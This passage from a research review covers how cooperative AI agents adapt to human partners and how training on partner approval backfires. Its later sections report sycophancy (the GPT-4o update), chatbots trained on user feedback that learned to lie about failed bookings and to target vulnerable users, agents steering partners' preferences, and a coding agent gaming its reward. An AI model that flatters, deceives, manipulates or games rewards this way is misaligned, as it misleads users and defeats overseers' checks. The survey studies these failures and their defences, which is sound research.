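The third row is less impressive than it looks because Poddar and colleagues had removed the questions on which the two users agreed. On each remaining question, a model with one answer for everybody could be right about only one user, so it can't do better than 50% if both users appear equally often. The first row shows how small the benefit becomes when people mostly agree.

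All of these users were simulated with consistent preferences. The method still outperformed the ordinary model when a quarter of a user's answers were reversed, but real partners may be inconsistent in less random ways.

The method can also stop working without an obvious sign. The KL penalty is smallest when the encoder gives the same estimate for every user, and training sometimes settles on this solution, leaving a reward model that ignores z. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests for this by reversing all of a user's answers to create an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. If the encoder's estimate barely changes, z carries no information about the user. The paper bases its remedy on the same comparison. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) reports a cruder failure, in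 which the encoder produced invalid numbers in two simulated robot environments.

That paper used 60 comparisons to adapt to each user. If every comparison involved two one-minute games, a partner would have to play for two hours before the agent could adapt. Poddar and colleagues got the same performance with half as many comparisons by choosing those that would reveal most about z.

### Learning from each correction

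An agent can learn about its partner from corrections, without asking separate questions. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) simulates a person and a robot putting objects away. The person picks an object, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. The robot keeps a score for every combination of object and place. After a correction, it lowers the score of the place it chose by a fixed amount α and raises the score of the person's choice by the same amount.

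Suppose a bowl scores 2.0 for the top shelf and 1.5 for the bottom one. The robot puts it on the top shelf and the person moves it down. With α = 1, the top shelf's score falls to 1.0 and the bottom shelf's rises to 2.5, so the robot will choose the bottom shelf next time. If the person leaves the bowl alone, the scores stay the same.

A robot that started with blank scores would make many mistakes, so Newman and colleagues trained a large network on 1,000 simulated people to predict starting scores from the latest actions. With five objects and five places, the robot using these scores chose the right place 77% of the time before any updating. With 25 of each, it chose correctly 41% of the time, compared with 29% using a simple linear model with the same training.

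Updating the scores also takes far less computation than updating the large network. With 25 objects and 25 places, it takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 400 million for the network. This matters because a robot that pauses after every correction is tiresome to work with. The drawback is that the robot keeps separate scores for each object, so correcting where it puts one bowl doesn't directly change where it puts another.

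The simulated people corrected every mistake, but a real person may leave a bowl on the wrong shelf because moving it isn't worth the trouble. Language-model assistants have a similar problem. *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts a reply as a failure if the simulated user sends a follow-up request and as a success if the conversation ends. That works when the simulated user always complains about a bad reply, but a real user who gives up in frustration would count as satisfied.

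### Letting the partner set the weights

Behavior Shaping, the method of McDonald and Gonzalez, avoids guessing by giving the partner the controls. One policy trains with random reward weights that it can see, so it can later follow the weights a partner chooses. Each cook's three weights come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both cooks earn R, which is 1 point per delivered dish, and each also earns its own weights ω for what it does itself:

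r = R + ω₁ · delivered + ω₂ · added an onion + ω₃ · plated

where each behaviour counts as 1 if the cook has just done it and 0 otherwise. A cook with ω₂ = −1 loses 3 points by filling a pot, more than the 1 point that the dish will bring, so it learns to leave the onions to its partner. A cook with ω₁ = 1 earns 2 points for a dish it delivers and 1 for a dish its partner delivers. Because both cooks are copies of one policy with different weights, each also learns to work with partners who have all sorts of habits.

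McDonald and Gonzalez first tested whether this variety produces a better partner when nobody adjusts the weights. They set all the weights to zero, hid them, and had 59 people compare the agent with one from ordinary self-play. Each person made ten comparisons, two in each of the five original kitchens, after playing with each agent for 45 seconds.

The Behavior Shaping agent scored higher, and people preferred it, in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, so this experiment can't separate score from preference. In Forced Coordination, the agent's cook does all the potting, plating and delivering, and the other cook only passes supplies. The random weights therefore add no variety to the supplier's behaviour, and a supplier in training sometimes had a partner with no incentive to cook.

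The second experiment gave 116 people three versions of the agent:

- With the controllable version, they could encourage or discourage delivering dishes (which included plating) and putting onions in pots.
- With the fixed version, they could see the settings, which were random, but not change them.
- With the hidden version, the settings were also random and people couldn't see them.

The fixed and hidden versions never discouraged both behaviours. Each person played in two kitchens, with three rounds per version in each and a tenth round with the version of their choice. They earned a bonus for every dish. After each round, they rated the agent on sliders with 21 steps. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to the ratings with the others held constant:

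| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed settings, compared with hidden ones | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Controllable settings, compared with hidden ones | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra point of score | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

If the regression counts score in dishes, as the first experiment did, control added as much enjoyment as 1.1 extra dishes (1.39 divided by 1.23), with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5 dishes. This is one of the few estimates of how people trade score against another quality of a partner. It comes from ratings, though, so it doesn't prove that anyone would give up a dish, and its bonus, to keep the controls. The choices for the tenth round also suggest that people valued control. In every kitchen, the model predicts that most people would pick the controllable agent, even after accounting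 for their scores with each version.

People enjoyed an agent more when it seemed to follow its settings, and this mattered more when they had chosen the settings themselves. Each one-step increase in perceived obedience went with a 0.57-step increase in enjoyment for the fixed agent and a 0.73-step increase for the controllable one. Controls that don't work properly may therefore annoy people more than having no controls.

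In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, even though different settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people value predictability, because an agent with a single job is easier to anticipate. The regression casts some doubt on this, since just showing people the settings made the agent seem almost as predictable as letting them control the settings did, but hardly more enjoyable. People may instead have wanted a clear division of labour, or may not have discovered in three rounds which settings scored best.

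### Is it the fit or the control?

People could have liked the controllable agent because it behaved as they wanted or because they got to decide how it behaved. If the behavior is what matters to them, an agent that infers the right settings should please them just as much, but if they value deciding, they would be less satisfied with that agent even if it inferred their preferences perfectly.

The experiment can't separate the effect of having controls from the effect of getting preferred settings, because a fixed agent's random settings often differed from what the person would have chosen. A better comparison would give people an agent with their favourite settings but no controls.

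*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* suggests that people place some value on making the decision themselves. All but two of its participants preferred the version in which they could tell the robot how to divide the assembly work. Their reasons included more control, a more active role and a more predictable robot. They also took on more work when they could choose, completing 8.7 activities on average, while the automatic version gave the person and the robot seven each.

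### How much does the partner want to do?

An equal split would have left those participants with less work than they chose. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2023), in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks*, call such wishes contribution preferences. One of their examples is a person who doesn't trust a robot with glassware and would rather unload it from the dishwasher themselves. The team's reward has three parts:

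R = R_task + R_robot(robot's action) + R_human(person's action)

The robot knows the task reward and its own reward, which describes the jobs it can do safely, but it has to infer the person's reward. Candon and colleagues' pizza robot could confuse what people do with what they want the robot to do, because its method used the same weights for both. When someone keeps reaching for glasses, this robot avoids that mistake by inferring that they want that job and leaving the glasses to them.

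To interpret an action, the robot assumes that the person expects it to respond in the best possible way:

P(action | preferences) ∝ e^(β · best reward the team could then get)

The robot multiplies these probabilities together for all the actions it has seen to update its belief about the person's preferences. One version also chooses actions that give the person a choice that will reveal those preferences, which sometimes means standing still at first.

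This kind of inference depends on the assumed model of how the person behaves. In simulations, a rival method did better when the simulated people deliberately acted to teach the robot, because it was designed for people who do. Zhao and colleagues' method did better when the simulated people simply assumed the robot would cooperate.

Five real people then tried four robots. In the final round, teams with the robot that looked for revealing choices earned 86% of the best possible reward, compared with 48% for teams with the rival method's robot. With only five people, this result is encouraging at most. The researchers had to know each person's rewards to calculate these percentages, so the participants were probably acting on preferences the experiment gave them.

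Surveys about AI at work and at home show how much people's preferences vary. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes research in which workers rated 844 tasks in 104 occupations on a five-level scale from full automation to essential human control. According to *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), these workers often favoured a partnership and wanted to keep more of the work than experts thought necessary. The second paper's own participants wanted more automation if they trusted the AI or expected to save money, and less if they feared losing personal fulfilment. Their answers also depended heavily on the task, so an agent can't assume that a partner who likes to delegate one task will want to delegate others.

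### Working with a stranger

An agent knows least about its partner at the beginning, when the partner is forming a first impression. Designers of recommendation systems call this the cold start problem. One solution is to start with a sensible average policy, which Newman and colleagues refine by predicting starting scores.

Another way is to learn from a practice task. In *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023) observed how people did a standard task, used this to predict their next steps in a different assembly, and kept updating the predictions as they worked. People spent less time waiting for this robot than for one that only reacted to them, and had a better experience with it. Much of that benefit may come from anticipating people's steps in general rather than from fitting the individual,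 though both the practice task and the updates made the predictions more accurate.

The agent can also ask questions, but answering them takes effort, which is why Sun and colleagues' simulated users penalized the agent for asking. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning*, Vats, Zhao and colleagues (2025) plan the questions over a whole series of tasks. Their robot can ask the person to teach it a skill, state a preference or help with the job, and it picks the combination that should require the least effort overall. A question that isn't worth asking for one plate may be worth asking if the robot has a hundred more to handle.

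People notice when an agent adapts to them. In a test of *CooT* (2025), 36 people played eight consecutive rounds of Overcooked with each of four agents. Half preferred the agent that adapted to its partner from round to round, twice the share expected by chance, and many wrote that its coordination improved over time. Studies with only one game per agent would miss most of this effect.

### When the preference changes

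The longer a collaboration lasts, the more likely the partner is to want something new. Newman and colleagues changed each simulated person's preference after 10 of 20 episodes. Their agent's accuracy fell less than that of the alternatives. But with 25 objects, it recovered more slowly than the large network did when that network kept training.

*Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studied 21 people playing chess with an AI partner. On each turn, players decided whether to choose the type of piece or the move, and the AI chose the other. They usually kept the same role, but sometimes switched because of how good the AI seemed, how hard each decision was, or how much they wanted to steer the game.

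The players' eyes wandered over the board more before a switch. A program that predicted switches from such signals scored 0.56, where guessing would score 0.39 and perfect prediction 1. That is too unreliable for an agent to reassign roles by itself, but it might be enough to decide when to offer a change.

Moves after a switch were also worse on average. Players may have switched because the position was difficult, so this doesn't mean that switching harmed them.

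### A wish, a habit or a mistake?

All the methods that learn from behaviour assume that what people do reveals what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from Overcooked in which onion soup would score higher, but the human partner is making tomato soup. An agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method spoils the partner's plan, because all its training partners were trying to maximise the score. The paper proposes training with partners who have other preferences as well, including some that lower the score.

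That agent would help with the tomato soup, which is right if the person likes making it but wrong if they picked up a tomato by accident. Seeing the person choose repeatedly helps the agent tell which is more likely. Suppose 30% of partners prefer tomatoes and always take them, while the other 70% want points but take a tomato by mistake one time in five. The probability that a partner prefers tomatoes is then 68% after they take one and 91% after they take two in a row.

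A consistent misunderstanding is much harder to detect. Suppose a further 10% of partners wrongly believe that tomato soup is worth more, leaving 60% who are careless. The misinformed partners take a tomato every time, just like the 30% who prefer tomatoes. However long the agent watches, it can never be more than 75% sure that such a partner has a real preference, because only 30 of every 40 partners who always take tomatoes do. Habits cause the same problem. Someone who learned to walk around an agent that never moves aside may keep doing so with one that does, and the second agent could then conclude that its partner likes the longer route.

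A small intervention can often settle such cases where more observation can't. The agent could mention that onion soup earns more, or leave the short route clear, and see whether the partner acts differently. A partner who knows onion soup earns more and still reaches for the tomatoes probably wants to make tomato soup.

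## What goes wrong when the partner's approval is the target?

Training on partner feedback treats approval as a measure of how well the collaboration went. An agent can raise that measure without collaborating any better, in at least four ways:

| Failure | Why the reward rises | Example in a shared kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting the reward model | The model overrates behaviour that no partner has judged | The agent steps aside at every doorway, even when nobody is coming |
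| Flattery | Partners like agreement | The agent follows a bad plan without a warning |
| Changing the partner | The partner comes to want something easier to provide | The agent blocks the stove until the partner stops trying to cook |
| Pleasing now at a later cost | The partner gives the rating before the consequences arrive | The agent does every difficult step, so the partner never learns them |

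When an agent exploits the reward model, predicted approval rises, but real partners may be no happier. In the other three cases, the partner does approve, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't help.

### Errors in the reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be trained to raise a reward model's score before that score becomes misleading. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of a human judge. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of chatbot replies and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model to score highly on the smaller models. The large model's score, which stands for true approval, rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising.

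A simple formula fits the true score:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times the value of d at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7. The gain is gone by d = 7.4, and further training leaves people worse off than the original policy did.

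Random error explains part of this. If a predicted rating is the true value plus noise with the same variance, only half of the apparent gain from choosing high predictions is real, and the rest is noise. But such noise can't make the true score fall. The fall probably comes from larger errors on behaviour that the labels didn't cover. Agents that learn the quirks of a simulated user have the same problem.

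More preference data delays the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Strouse and colleagues' study of cooking partners produced fewer than that, although a simpler task may not need nearly as many. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier studies rarely examined how far training can move a policy with a given amount of preference data. Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that nearly the same formula fits these methods, and that correcting for a bias towards long answers didn't prevent the decline.

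### Flattery

Flattery, or sycophancy, means agreeing with people or praising them whether or not they deserve it. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

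The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some expert testers felt that the new model's behaviour was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI trusted the users and released it. We can't tell how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed the model's use of memory and recent data. Still, the case shows the danger of using approval both to train a model and to decide whether the training worked.

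In experiments, people often rate a flattering assistant higher even when its advice may serve them worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either affirmed their actions or didn't. People rated the affirming assistant's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more certain they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship with the other person.

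Nobody could check who had been right in those conflicts. In a companion experiment, 804 people imagined being someone whom online readers had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. The affirming reply reduced their willingness to make amends by 28%. Cheng and colleagues reported the same effect in the version published in *Science* in 2026, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people.

An assistant that agrees with its partner can help less than one that disagrees, as a theoretical example in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) shows. A driver picks the best of three routes 90% of the time and otherwise mistakes the second-best for it. An assistant that ranks the routes exactly as the driver does will suggest the best two, and the driver will still be wrong 10% of the time. If it suggests the best and the worst instead, the driver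 always chooses correctly.

Flattery seems to please people only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first gave the correct final answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering version 8.7%. Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. Their average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 with the accuracy-first version and 4.41 with the ordinary one, but the two flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. The accuracy-first version may also have been colder, so people weren't necessarily objecting to disagreement itself.

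In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 participants make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants rated the ordinary chatbot slightly more useful (by 0.07 points) and enjoyable (by 0.03 points) than one instructed to flatter more. The ordinary chatbot favoured whatever the person was already inclined to do, but still improved their accuracy on questions with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations.

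These results are consistent if approval rises with agreement up to roughly the level of current assistants and then levels off. Training on average ratings would then make a blunt agent more agreeable but wouldn't change an agreeable one much. Relying on that limit is risky, because the GPT-4o update went past it and trial users still liked the result. An average can also hide a minority who reward much more extreme behaviour.

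### Changing the partner

Suppose a partner who wants to lead plays ten games with an agent. If the agent always defers, the partner rates every game 5, for a total of 50. If the agent takes over, the partner rates the first three games 2, then gives up on leading and rates the other seven 7, for a total of 55. An agent that maximises total approval will take over. Chen and colleagues' proposal to reward the whole interaction discourages short-sighted guessing, but it would also encourage the agent to take over.

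*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models cases where an agent's actions can change its partner's preferences. It writes the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ is the partner's current preferences. The same action can be bad by the partner's old preferences and good by the new ones. An agent that counted only the old preferences would be tied to wishes the partner has outgrown, while one that counted only the new ones could create whatever preferences are easiest to satisfy. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

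An Overcooked experiment shows that an agent can learn to steer its partner. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents entirely on recordings of people cooking together, then tested them with ten people under changed rewards. In one version, soup made only with tomatoes earned double. The agent stood between its partner and the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, then returned to its own work. In another, soup earned double if the human delivered it. The agent left a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and plated the soup.

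Nobody in the recordings had used the plate trick. The agent had combined one event in which a player put down a plate with another in which a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. Agents that influenced their partners also scored higher with people than agents that imitated human play. When Hong and colleagues replaced the person in the tomato task with a program that always took onions, the agents all scored about the same, which is good evidence that the extra points came from changes in what people did.

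The study shows that an agent can find ways to influence people without being told to. It doesn't show that training on approval leads to manipulation, because the agents learned from task reward and the study measured points, not satisfaction. The influence helped the team here, but Hong and colleagues call it "a double-edged sword" because an agent with the wrong objective could steer people just as effectively.

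The most direct evidence that rewarding approval can produce manipulation comes from chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation higher. The model learned to encourage users and leave out the drawbacks. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

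When only 2% of simulated users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model also learned to recognise those users and gave it only to them, while treating everyone else properly. It showed little or no change on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers had designed so that harmful replies would earn their approval. It shows what training can do if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found that fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a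 thumbs-up more often than usual. This is only a correlation, but training on those ratings would reward the same kind of conversation.

### Satisfied now, sorry later

Someone who rates advice as soon as they receive it is rating the result they expect. The adviser influences that expectation, so it can earn a high rating by making the result sound better than it will be. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the customer couldn't. They trained one version on ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the simulated customer found out how the purchase had turned out.

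Two hundred people then used one of the two versions to shop for an item that had to meet a given requirement, such as an 8K screen. Usefulness was 1 for buying the cheapest suitable item, less than 1 for a more expensive suitable item, 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for an unsuitable item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
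| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave nearly the same immediate ratings to an assistant that helped them and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is the strongest evidence for any of the four failures, because real people made the choices and the outcome had a definite value. However, the delay lasted only minutes, and people learned only whether the product met the requirement.

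Loss of skill takes longer to appear, and the evidence for it is weaker. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) reports a problem-solving experiment with novices. A less flattering chatbot corrected people's misconceptions and improved their performance, while a very flattering one left them relying on bad advice. People rated both equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable.

Other harms may occur outside the task. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that the effect described in its title develops over time. In one of its studies, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

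### Does a shared task expose an agent that only pleases?

Most of this evidence comes from conversations about opinions, purchases or personal problems, which have no task score. In Overcooked, an agent that goes along with every bad plan will deliver fewer dishes, just as the *Honor of Kings* agent that followed its partner around won fewer games.

The designer can use the score to spot a problem more reliably than the partner can. A person who has cooked with only one agent can't tell whether 15 dishes is a good result. In Hanabi, Siu and colleagues found only a weak link between final scores and ratings. In Bo's experiment, 71% of people didn't notice the flattery even though they had a problem to solve. If the partner's rating is the only reward, a falling score may have almost no effect on training.

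*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding agent on the responses of real users, sometimes releasing a new version every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the agent's edits to the code. The agent learned to ask a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Users might well have seen these questions as polite, but by watching the work itself, the team noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

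Some failures would leave the score unchanged or even raise it. Hong and colleagues' agent gained points by steering its partner, and an agent that does all the difficult cooking may deliver more dishes while its partner learns nothing. Flattery that loses the team no points would not show up in the score either. Shared work therefore protects best against an agent that pleases its partner instead of working. It protects much less against an agent that works well but also manipulates its partner.

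### How well do the defences work?

Delayed ratings have the best experimental support, which comes from the shopping study. They work when the consequences arrive soon or a program can simulate them reasonably well. They don't protect a partner whose preferences the agent has changed, because someone who has given up on leading may be just as satisfied afterwards. Waiting longer also gives the agent more time to change those preferences.

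Outside judges can notice what the partner misses, as OpenAI's testers did. Williams and colleagues also point out that an agent usually knows nothing about the particular judge and so can't exploit that person's weaknesses. But when they used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the results were mixed. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but began talking users out of making them, which was harder for the judge to recognise. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests. Sharma and colleagues likewise found that a reward model meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering one.

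A penalty for departing from the original policy limits good changes as well as bad ones. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, it had much the same effect as stopping training early and gave no better true score for the same amount of change. It also can't remove flattery that was there from the start, and Naveed and Fain's ordinary assistant already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time. The average change in policy, measured by KL divergence, also won't reveal an agent that targets a few people. If the divergence is 5 with 2% of partners and zero with everyone else, the average is only 0.1.

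Keeping task reward in the objective helps when pleasing the partner lowers the task score, because training then favours flattery only if the weight λ on ratings is large enough. In OpenAI's account, flattery grew when other signals diluted the main reward, which fits this pattern. But if flattery doesn't lower the task score, any positive λ favours it. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from one of the four versions, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably, so a task reward for good emails would have done almost nothing to discourage flattery.

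Agents can also game task reward, as the bicycle that rode in circles shows. Hand-written partner terms have the same weakness when they lead to levelling down. Cursor's agent once learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because training discarded those attempts instead of penalising them. Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, a news report on a later version, describes new kinds of cheating in training tasks that rewarded the agent for passing software tests.

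This is a reason to use both partner feedback and task reward. A program that passes its tests by a trick will usually annoy its user, and Jackson and colleagues treat each such case as evidence of a flaw in the reward. Counting the dishes will expose a cook who pleases everyone but never reaches the pot. The combination fails when both signals miss the same problem, for example when the partner judges the agent by the score it has learned to cheat.

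## How can task score and satisfaction be balanced?

An agent trained on both task reward and partner feedback needs a rule for cases where the two conflict. The table extends the kitchen example from the first section. It keeps policies A and B, leaves out the extreme five-dish policy, and adds two hypothetical policies, C and D, that training could also produce. It gives dishes per game and ratings out of 7, and its last three columns show dishes + λ × rating.

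| Policy | Dishes | Rating | Total at λ = 5 | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.0 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| B | 19 | 5.5 | 46.5 | 74 | 101.5 |
| C | 14 | 6.0 | 44 | 74 | 104 |
| D | 15.5 | 5.8 | 44.5 | 73.5 | 102.5 |

All four policies are on the Pareto front, because switching from any one of them to another loses either dishes or rating points. A policy with 18 dishes and a rating of 5.0 wouldn't be on it, since B is better on both. Measurements are enough to rule out a policy like that, but choosing among the four requires a judgement about how much a rating point is worth.

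### A fixed weight

With a fixed weight, training favours A when λ is below 0.4, B when it is between 0.4 and 10, and C when it is above 10. No weight selects D, because B has a higher total than D whenever λ is below about 11.7, and C has a higher total than D whenever λ is above 7.5. On a graph of dishes against rating, D lies below the straight line from B to C, and a weighted sum is never highest at a point below a line between two other policies.

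The dent also makes the outcome sensitive to the weight. Raising λ from 9.9 to 10.1 replaces B with C, which means five fewer dishes per game, and no value of λ gives a result in between.

Losing D may not matter much. An agent that plays B in 40% of games and C in the rest averages 16 dishes and a rating of 5.8, which is half a dish more than D at the same rating. If only averages matter, the designer should prefer the mixture. But the games played with B have a rating of 5.5, and a partner who plays repeatedly may dislike an agent that behaves differently from game to game. D is the better choice if every game has to be about equally good for the partner.

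### Putting dishes and ratings on one scale

Rating points and dishes have no common unit, so choosing a weight means deciding how many rating points a dish is worth. Sun and colleagues simply added up their three rewards, so the sizes they chose for each bonus and penalty determined how much each reward counted.

A common remedy is to rescale each quantity by its range and weight them equally. Among the four policies, dish counts span 6 and ratings span 3, so one rating point counts as much as two dishes. If the designer adds the five-dish policy with its perfect rating of 7.0, the ranges become 15 and 4, and a rating point counts as much as 3.75 dishes. B wins either way, but if the scores were closer, adding a policy that nobody would use could change the result. It is safer to ask directly how many dishes a rating point is worth.

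Timing matters too. Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, built a program that assigns workers to production lines in a car-parts factory, one slot at a time. Each assignment earns up to 1 point for how much the worker likes the job, with similar rewards for experience and for low physical strain. Fairness depends on the whole schedule, so the program receives that reward only once, at the end:

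fairness = 1 − 4 × (variance of the workers' average preference scores)

The score is 1 if all workers get jobs that they like equally well on average. The formula multiplies the variance by 4 because the largest possible variance is one-quarter.

One of the paper's examples has 83 slots. If the average preference score is 0.6, the assignments earn about 50 points in total, while perfect fairness earns 1. Nasuta and colleagues therefore multiply the fairness score by 83, so that both totals can reach 83.

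Rewards with equal maximums can still have unequal influence. The fairness score falls to zero only if half of the workers get only jobs they hate and the other half get only jobs they love. If workers' average preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the fairness score is 0.84, and halving the deviation raises it to 0.96. After the multiplication, this gain adds about 10 points, as much as raising the preference score of every assignment by 0.12. A designer should check how much each reward changes between realistic schedules, as well as its maximum.

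The multiplier of 83 is also correct only if later rewards count in full. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the last of 83 steps would keep only 44% of its value, while the rewards for assignments would keep 68% on average, so the multiplier would have to be about 129. A partner's rating at the end of a long game needs the same correction.

With suitable scaling, a weighted sum can produce good compromises. When Nasuta and colleagues used their simplest search method and rewarded preference but not experience or low strain, the schedules scored 0.60 on preference and 0.42 on experience. Rewarding experience alone gave 0.43 on preference and 0.60 on experience. Weighting preference, experience and low strain equally gave 0.57 on preference and 0.52 on experience, close to the best result on both. But this search method always picks the assignment with the highest immediate reward,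 so fairness can't affect its choices until the last slot, however large the multiplier.

### A minimum for one quantity

The designer can instead set a minimum average rating, such as 5.7, and choose the policy that delivers the most dishes among those that meet it. Only C and D meet it, and D delivers more dishes, so this rule selects D, which no weight could do. The minimum also has the same effect whether a dish earns 1 point or 20.

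A designer usually can't list every possible policy and cross out those that fail. The standard way to build a minimum into training is a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = E[dishes] + λ(E[rating] − 5.7)

For any given λ, this is the weighted sum again, minus a constant. But now training adjusts the weight as well. After each batch of games, it applies the rule

λ ← max(0, λ − η(average rating − 5.7))

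where η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises while the rating is too low and falls once the rating is above the minimum. If the agent meets the standard easily, λ drops to zero and the agent trains on dishes alone.

In the kitchen, this procedure alternates between B and C instead of settling on D. When λ is between 0.4 and 10, training favours B, whose rating is 0.2 too low, so λ rises. Above 10, training favours C, whose rating is 0.3 higher than necessary, so λ falls. λ therefore stays near 10, and training favours B about 60% of the time and C about 40%. Together they average 17 dishes and a rating of exactly 5.7. That is more dishes than D delivers, but a designer who stops training at a random moment has a 60% chance of getting an agent that misses the standard.

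A penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall can select D:

dishes − k · max(0, 5.7 − rating)²

With k = 100, B loses 4 points and falls to 15, while D loses nothing and stays at 15.5. C has 14, and A is far below zero. D therefore scores highest, as it does for any k above 87.5.

The final value of λ measures how much task score is lost per extra rating point near the minimum. If λ is 10, raising the rating by another tenth of a point means one fewer dish. If that loss seems too large, the designer can lower the minimum.

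Any minimum for average satisfaction has to be checked against an estimate. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, it takes about 600 of them to be reasonably sure that a policy with a measured average of 5.8 has a true average above 5.7. If the ratings come from a reward model or simulated user that is too generous, the agent can also appear to meet the minimum when real people's ratings would average below it.

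### A strict order of priority

A designer who cares about dishes first and ratings second could use ratings only to break ties. In the kitchen, this rule selects A, because no other policy delivers 20 dishes. Exact ties are rare, so the rule usually ignores ratings. It becomes more useful if it allows a small loss in dishes. Choosing the highest-rated policy within 5% of the best score selects B, and widening the margin to 25% selects D.

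Nasuta and colleagues schedule their factory's production before assigning workers. One program decides which line makes which parts and when, so as to finish early and avoid late deliveries. A second program then assigns workers within that fixed timetable, so no worker's preference can delay a part. They separated the two problems because early attempts to solve them together often found no workable plan in a reasonable time.

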